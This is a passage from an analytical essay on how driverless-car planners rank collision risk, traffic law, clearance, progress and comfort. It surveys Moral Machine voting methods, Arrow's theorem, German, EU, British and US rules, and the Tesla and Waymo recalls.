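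Awad and colleagues also sorted 130 countries into three clusters with similar preferences. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. MIT News reported that people in the third cluster, the Southern, tended more strongly to spare the young, especially compared with people in the Eastern cluster.

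Critics have questioned whether players would make these distinctions if they didn't have to. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that most people preferred to treat the potential victims equally when they had that option. As with the driving videos, players see definite outcomes, not the probabilities a planner has to work with. Players also mostly compare victims, so their answers don't help a designer rank lane keeping against clearance.

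Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used an earlier set of Moral Machine data, with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could vote on new dilemmas. It has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons between pairs of outcomes, about 14 per person in this case.
2. Learn a model of each person's preferences from features such as the number and age of the victims.
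3. Combine the individual models into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to predict how everyone would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

The system would act only if there was no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle it.

In the combined model, each outcome a has an average score μ(a), and random variation accounts for disagreement. The share of people who prefer a to b is Φ(μ(a) − μ(b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, a gap of 1 means about 84% prefer a. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the outcome with the highest average score wins, or at least ties, under the Borda count, plurality voting and many other common rules, so the choice of voting rule hardly matters. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other definitions of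 when one outcome beats another, but leaves open how to stop people from manipulating the system.

This agreement doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the combined model, like the Bradley–Terry model, can't represent a cycle. If Ana, Ben and Chloe's goals score 2, 1 and 0 for first, second and third place, each goal averages 1, so a model based on the averages predicts an even split on every pair. The actual votes split two to one on every pair, but averaging removes that disagreement before the vote takes place.

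The published algorithm averages the weights it learns for each person, so it also compares strength of feeling between people. Because it assumes the same amount of random variation for everyone, someone who answers consistently gets larger weights, and so more influence, than someone who hesitates. But consistent answers don't prove stronger feelings. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves make a related criticism of a system for allocating donated kidneys. If 90% of people would favour a young patient over an old one, they write, it doesn't follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

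### Adopting only what everyone shares

A regulator could instead adopt only the priorities that appear in everyone's ranking. Suppose three groups rank five rules:

| Group | Ranking, most important first |
|---|---|
| Road safety agency | Collision, lawfulness, clearance, progress, comfort |
| Cyclists' association | Collision, clearance, lawfulness, comfort, progress |
| Robotaxi company | Collision, progress, comfort, lawfulness, clearance |

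All three put collisions first, which settles four of the ten pairs of rules, but they don't agree on any of the other six. When a van blocks the lane, the car might cross a solid line, pass too close, wait, or swerve uncomfortably. If none of these options involves a collision and each breaks a different rule, the shared ranking can't eliminate any of them.

This method never overrules anyone, because each group's ranking refines the shared one. Every strict preference between trajectories that the shared rulebook implies therefore also holds for every group. But any group can remove a priority from the shared ranking by rejecting it, and everyone would still have this veto if unranked pairs were treated as ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard proved that some group always has such vetoes if a method keeps Arrow's other conditions but allows ties to be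 intransitive.

A regulator may find more agreement by comparing drives than by comparing rules. In this example, all three groups would prefer a slightly bumpy drive to a smooth one if only the bumpy drive were lawful, left enough room and arrived on time. The agency would prefer it because it is lawful, the cyclists because it leaves enough room, and the company because it is on time. Yet the two drives are incomparable under the shared ranking of rules, because none of those three rules ranks above comfort for every group. A regulator could therefore apply each group's ranking to the drives first, and then keep only the comparisons on which all the groups agree.

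The regulator could also accept priorities with very broad support instead of unanimity, but cycles can still occur if the required majority is too small. No single ranking can contain every priority in a cycle, so each person must reject at least one. A cycle of k priorities therefore can't occur if fewer than one person in k rejects each priority. With the seven groups of rules in ScenicRules, a cycle can contain at most seven priorities, so requiring support from more than six-sevenths of people, or about 86%, would rule out all cycles. That is a demanding standard, given how often annotators disagreed about drives.

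### Deliberation and delegation

Discussion can help even if it doesn't produce agreement. Some political theorists think it can make people's rankings single-peaked by leading them to see the choice in the same terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites empirical evidence that this sometimes happens. With three options, rankings can be single-peaked only if there is an option that nobody puts last, but Ana, Ben and Chloe each put a different goal last. If the others persuaded Ben to move collision risk above progress, majority votes would rank collision risk first, lawfulness second and progress third.

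Disagreements about a single number are easier to settle. If three panel members want cars to leave cyclists 1, 1.5 and 2.5 metres, and each prefers distances closer to their own choice, 1.5 metres beats any alternative in a majority vote. The other two members can't gain by misstating their choice, because the middle value would either stay the same or move further from what they want. A panel might therefore make more progress by voting on one required distance at a time than by voting on whether clearance outranks lawfulness. However, voting on several numbers together can produce cycles again.

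A government can also assign the decision to an accountable body. The theorem still matters here, because a committee has to combine its members' rankings, and its chair may control the order of the votes. But a committee can use crash data and arguments about rights, which a list of preferences leaves out, and can publish its reasons. It may also reject a popular preference, as Germany's ethics commission did in 2017 when it opposed distinguishing between potential victims by age. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow public opinion on this, but warn that those who don't will have to explain themselves when a car sacrifices a child.

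## Rankings set by law and regulators

Lawmakers have already settled some priorities between requirements. Germany began with the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives that published 20 rules in 2017. The commission ranked people above animals and property, so a car in an unavoidable accident must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. It also rejected distinctions between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

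The commission admitted that following this priority could hurt more people than the avoided accident would have, for example if the property damage caused an oil spill from a tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid. It adopted the rule anyway because cars could apply it and because it offered the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases.

The commission's members didn't fully agree on whether cars should take the number of victims into account. They thought programming cars to reduce that number could be justified if it lowered the risk for every road user equally, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. A policy that halved the risk for pedestrians but raised it for cyclists would fail this test, even if it saved lives overall. But the commission refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others. For cases where several people are already in danger,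 it thought saving as many as possible might be reasonable, but it reached no consensus and recommended further study.

### What German and EU law require

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted only some of these rules. It added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, as amended in May 2026). Under this section, a car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce damage. If every option harms some legally protected interest, the system must consider how important each interest is, with human life at the top. If every option endangers someone's life, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. The section has no rule about the number of people in danger.

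The act also ranks traffic law above progress. Suppose a van has broken down in the car's lane, and the only way past is to cross a solid line illegally. The procedure is then as follows:

1. The car stops in the safest place it can and turns on its hazard lights.
2. It suggests a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, to a human "technical supervisor" and sends data about the scene.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it doesn't endanger traffic safety.

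If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the car must refuse it and stay in, or return to, a safe stop.

Phan-Minh and colleagues would let the car cross the line by itself if that was safe, because they rank freedom from deadlock above lawfulness. Germany's procedure is closer to the philosopher Ruth Chang's suggestion that machines should stop and ask a human when a choice is hard. The German procedure keeps a person responsible for the exception, but the car blocks the road until that person responds. It applies to continuing a trip, so it doesn't require a car to stop instead of swerving around a fallen rider.

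Cars can also qualify for German roads through EU type approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The regulation covers fully automated vehicles that operate in predefined areas, on fixed routes or as self-parking cars. As adopted in 2022, it requires a car to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life" in both ordinary driving and emergencies. Like the German act, it forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. It also forbids ranking the lives of people outside the car below those of its occupants.

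Cars must also consider how vulnerable road users are, but vulnerability is hard to separate from personal characteristics. A planner can presumably treat a cyclist as more vulnerable than someone inside a car. It is less clear whether the planner may treat a frail pedestrian as more vulnerable than a fit one. Geisslinger and colleagues avoided the question by leaving age out of their harm estimates.

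### The partial order and its gaps

To see how much of a ranking these texts provide, take six goals: protecting life, preventing injury, protecting property, obeying traffic law, making progress and comfort. One reasonable reading of the German and EU texts together is:

- life > injury > property > progress and comfort
- life > traffic law > progress and comfort

This reading puts injury above property because the commission explicitly did so, while the German act only requires a car to consider the importance of each interest. It puts progress and comfort at the bottom because avoiding damage and obeying traffic law are compulsory. The resulting partial order ranks 12 of the 15 pairs. The three unranked pairs are traffic law and injury, traffic law and property, and progress and comfort.

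The unresolved conflict between obeying traffic law and avoiding injury matters most in practice. The EU regulation requires cars to use "evasive steering" to avoid foreseeable collisions, which can mean crossing a lane line. It also requires them to comply with national traffic rules and states no exception for emergencies, though general law may supply one. In Germany, a person can justify breaking a traffic rule to avert an immediate danger if the interest they protect substantially outweighs the one they harm. But that test was written for someone reacting to a particular danger, and a court might apply it differently to a priority that an engineer programmed years earlier.

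Software can't use W, the evaluator from Phan-Minh and colleagues, to fill these gaps. The longest chain in the order has four goals, but traffic law belongs only to chains of three, so no consistent evaluator exists. The goals also break the method's independence requirement, because a drive that injures nobody also kills nobody. Ranking injury above traffic law would put every goal in a chain of four, but W would then treat traffic law and property as equal. Ranking traffic law above property instead would make W treat traffic law and injury as equal, so crossing a solid line would count as much as hurting someone.

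"Traffic law" also contains many rules that can conflict with each other. In Censi and colleagues' obstacle example, trajectory a stops at the obstacle, b passes too close to it, and c crosses the line. If the law forbids both b and c, the German act favours a, at least until a supervisor approves something else, whereas the rulebook in the example ranked a last.

Some legal provisions can't be written as a ranking. The EU regulation allows a manufacturer to protect occupants and people outside the vehicle equally, and its wording doesn't rule out favouring those outside, but it forbids favouring occupants. A rulebook that left the two groups unranked would permit all three options. The ban on using personal characteristics can't be written as a ranking either, because it restricts how a planner scores harm. A regulator who published a partial order would therefore also have to list the priorities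 manufacturers may not add and the inputs they may not use to score harm.

Without a risk threshold, the priority for human life would rule out driving altogether, since all driving carries some risk. The EU regulation defines an "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. It leaves the manufacturer to define the detailed acceptance criteria, taking into account available accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. This sets a rough standard for the overall safety of a company's cars, but does not specify how much risk a car may take when it passes a particular group of pedestrians.

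### Great Britain's two tests

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass separate tests of safety and legality, neither of which outranks the other, before the government authorises it to drive itself. It drives "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

The second test limits risk, so it doesn't require perfect compliance. A car that occasionally crosses a solid line to avoid a fallen rider could still have an acceptably low risk of infractions. A car that broke the speed limit on every trip to keep up with traffic probably could not, even if its maker showed that speeding was safer. The Act therefore distinguishes rare exceptions from habits fairly well, but it doesn't determine which requirement should take priority in a particular emergency.

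Ministers must also write a *statement of safety principles*. The Act requires them to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. This standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British courts already use a similar standard to decide whether someone has driven carelessly.

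The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* explains that the Secretary of State must have particular regard to the safety principles when deciding whether vehicles can travel safely and autonomously. The principles also have a statutory role in monitoring after authorisation. The government consulted on a draft in 2026. The law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the draft contained ten principles, that the consultation closed on 9 September, and that the full regime should begin in the second half of 2027. The final version will go to Parliament for approval in 2027, according to the ministerial statement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

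The hard cases were already under discussion in 2018, when the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. Each question concerns a possible exception to a specific rule, which is easier to debate than whether safety outranks lawfulness in general.

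### When obeying a traffic rule would raise the risk

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. These systems must comply with national traffic rules and avoid any collision they can safely avoid without causing another. The regulation doesn't rank these two duties. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would require manufacturers to make a structured argument that their systems are safe.

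US states write traffic law, while federal vehicle standards mostly cover equipment. However, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can force a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and it has treated some driving behaviour as a defect. Federal law therefore does not directly rank safety against traffic rules, and NHTSA considers a broken traffic rule mainly as evidence of risk.

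California recently changed how it enforces traffic rules on driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must pass on to the state's motor vehicle department within 72 hours. The law sets no fine for a notice, but the notices give the department a record of repeated violations. A company whose car breaks a rule to avoid a crash may have to explain the decision afterwards.

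| Law | If obeying a traffic rule would raise the risk |
|---|---|
| Germany | The car may not continue its trip unlawfully without human approval, but a separate duty covers avoiding accidents |
| EU | Protecting life comes first; the order for lesser harms is not stated |
| Great Britain | Rare breaches can be acceptable, but frequent ones may prevent authorisation |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The car must obey the rule and avoid the collision, with no stated priority |
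| US federal law | The risk matters most, and a breach may be evidence of it |
| California | Police can report the breach, and the company may have to justify it |

### Recalls that changed how cars drive

Tesla's rolling-stop recall is a clear case of a regulator overruling a designer's ranking. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars with a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software. Tesla had designed the software to let cars pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The feature worked only if the driver had enabled it, every road into the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

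In the terms used for risk-aware rulebooks, Tesla ranked collision risk first, progress second and the duty to stop third when it let cars roll through stop signs. It considered the collision risk acceptable under the conditions in which the feature operated, and it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. NHTSA held that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash, and Tesla disabled the feature after meeting with the agency. NHTSA didn't have to show that the feature had hurt anyone, so the recall in effect ranked the duty to stop above progress even where Tesla considered the risk negligible.

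The agency's argument is stronger than it appears from Tesla's list of conditions. Those conditions depended on what the car detected, and a stop gives the car and its driver more time to notice someone they have missed. But the same argument would support stopping at many intersections without a stop sign. An all-way stop differs because a traffic authority has already decided that drivers must stop there, and other people rely on that.

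The problem returned on a larger scale in February 2023, when Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles. The software could go straight from a turn-only lane, enter an intersection without fully stopping at a stop sign, or proceed through a yellow light without enough caution. It could also respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. This time, no single setting controlled the behaviour. Tesla didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

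Waymo's school-bus recall is a less clear example of a ranking. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Austin's school district later reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out.

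Waymo's cars may have misjudged when they could stop waiting for the school bus, or failed to see its signals. Nothing suggests that Waymo chose to rank progress above the school-bus law. Its description of its record is still relevant to ranking. Its safety chief said that the cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but acknowledged that they should behave better around buses. Under a weighted score, a company could try to use such a record to offset a few illegal passes. The recall treated protecting children near buses as a requirement that good driving elsewhere couldn't make up for.

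### Who should complete the ranking

The law leaves gaps that someone has to fill before a car drives. Under the rulebook proposal, public authorities would set the main safety priorities and developers would add the rest. It is difficult to decide which gaps each should fill.

One argument for regulators doing more is legitimacy, since a cyclist doesn't choose which company's car passes her or agree to its priorities. The ethics commission wanted guidance on programming to be public, as transparent as possible and reviewed by an independent body. A common ranking would also help cars predict each other's behavior, which could prevent crashes like the one around the debris.

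But regulators are slow. Great Britain passed its Act in May 2024 and doesn't expect the full regime to be in place until the second half of 2027. A general priority can also fail in situations regulators didn't foresee, as the commission's own tanker example shows, and a detailed ranking could require every manufacturer to make the same mistake. Regulators can reduce these problems by ruling on specific conflicts, such as when a car may cross a solid line, and revising the rules as crash data arrive.

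Manufacturers know far more than regulators do about what their cars can detect, how quickly they can stop and which conflicts occur. They can also update a whole fleet within weeks. Waymo had updated its school-bus software by mid-November, about a month after the federal investigation began, though the Austin district later reported further violations. The commission gave manufacturers another argument when it said that genuine dilemmas depend on the situation and can't be clearly standardized in advance.

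A manufacturer's expertise does not entitle it to decide how much risk other people should bear for its customers' convenience. Pressure from customers may even lead it to put too much risk on others. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues reported in 2016 that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather ride in cars that protected their passengers. In the same year, a Mercedes executive appeared to say that the company's cars would save their occupants first, although the company later said he had been misquoted. The EU ban on putting occupants' lives first prevents companies from competing on this choice.

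A third option is to let manufacturers complete the ranking but require them to disclose and defend it in a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a US standard from 2020 written largely by Phil Koopman, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. In its safety case, a company could list each priority it added to the legal ranking, each risk threshold, how it scores each rule, and who bears the risk. An assessor could then check that the company's additions don't reverse any official priority. Publishing the list would also help prevent crashes between cars whose planners misjudge each other's priorities.

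Critics can object that a company with enough experts could write a convincing case for almost any ranking. A company whose network learned to drive from examples may not have a list of priorities to disclose. Assessors could test how the car behaves in scenes that force a choice, so that they don't rely entirely on the company's argument. The central catalogue of scenarios proposed by the ethics commission would help. A neutral body would hold it, and it would be used to develop common standards and possibly acceptance tests. If the catalogue were fully public, companies could tune their software to it, so assessors would need to keep some scenes secret.

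Assessors also need records of what cars do on the road. German law requires a car's owner to store data about unplanned lane changes and evasive manoeuvres, as well as accidents and near-accidents. The EU regulation as adopted in 2022 requires a record of an intentional lane crossing only if it happens within 30 seconds before certain events, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre. Under the EU rule, a car that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle without incident might therefore leave no record, and assessors would miss the kind of ordinary trade-off that reveals a car's priorities.

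Disclosure is probably enough when a trade-off mostly affects passengers, such as comfort against progress. It is weaker when strangers bear the consequences, since publishing a priority doesn't give them a say in it. A regulator could allow a car to break a traffic law only if this clearly lowers the risk of injury, and only for as long as necessary. The Waymo car in Austin could still have swerved around the fallen scooter rider, but Tesla's rolling stops would remain illegal. The regulator would still have to decide whether "as long as necessary" could cover an entire freeway trip spent speeding to keep up with traffic.
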